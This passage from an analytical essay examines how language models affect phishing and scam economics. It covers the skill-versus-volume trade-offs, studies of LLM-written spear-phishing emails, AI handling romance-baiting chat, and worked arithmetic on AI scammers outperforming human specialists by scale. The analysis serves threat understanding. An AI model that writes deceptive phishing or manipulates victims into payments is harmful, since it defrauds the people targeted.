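The skilled scammer is five times as likely as the crude one to fool one person, and 125 times as likely to fool all three. The crude scammer would have to target 6,250 firms to cause the same loss. There are only 1,000, so cheaper messages would not let it catch up.

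The result depends on each of the three people judging the request independently. If the second and third trust the first, the scammer has to fool only one person. The crude scammer would then succeed at 100 firms and the skilled one at 25, so volume would again matter more than skill. A firm that requires several signatures may therefore get little protection from them unless each person checks the request separately.

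### Whether scale came before skill

Criminals could reach many people without much skill long before LLMs, as Storm's pharmacy spam showed. By May 2023, LLMs had made it cheap to write a different email for each reader. Czybik and colleagues report that Hazell (2023), in *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*, generated, but did not send, emails to more than 600 members of the UK Parliament at a few cents per email.

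AI took a little longer to match human experts on quality. Experts were still well ahead in the first of Heiding and colleagues' tests, which *Devising and Detecting Phishing* reported in August 2023. Bethany and colleagues found a tie in 2024, and Heiding and colleagues had found one by that December. For short emails, AI therefore offered cheap personalisation without expert quality for about a year and a half at most. Even during that period, GPT-4's emails beat ordinary phishing.

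The period may have lasted longer for criminals who avoided commercial models, because the small open models in the German experiment did much worse than the expert. But the models in all these email tests are far weaker than those Squire tested in November 2026, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and several recent open models. A criminal using current AI would therefore probably get a higher click rate than the 10% in the German experiment, and open models have probably also closed the gap in quality for short emails.

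For long conversations, the order was partly reversed. A week-long trial by Gressel and colleagues suggests that by early 2025, AI was skilled enough to handle much of the friendly chat in romance-baiting scams, before criminals used it to replace the people doing that work.

AI could still run scams at scale before it is skilled enough to get victims to send large sums. Squire's simulated scams were cheap to run, but the payments were at most $70, and the buyer typically paid by the third turn. Nobody has tested how well an AI gets people to hand over their savings.

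A criminal group might use AI for this even if the AI is much less persuasive than the group's human specialists. Suppose 40 specialists can each handle 20 trusting victims a year and get large payments from 30% of them, for a total of 240 payments. An AI that can handle 10,000 trusting victims a year but succeeds with only 3% gets 300. If each payment is the same size, the AI brings in 25% more money despite being a tenth as persuasive. But the group has to find 10,000 people to befriend. If it can find only 800, the AI gets 24 payments, compared with 240 for the specialists.
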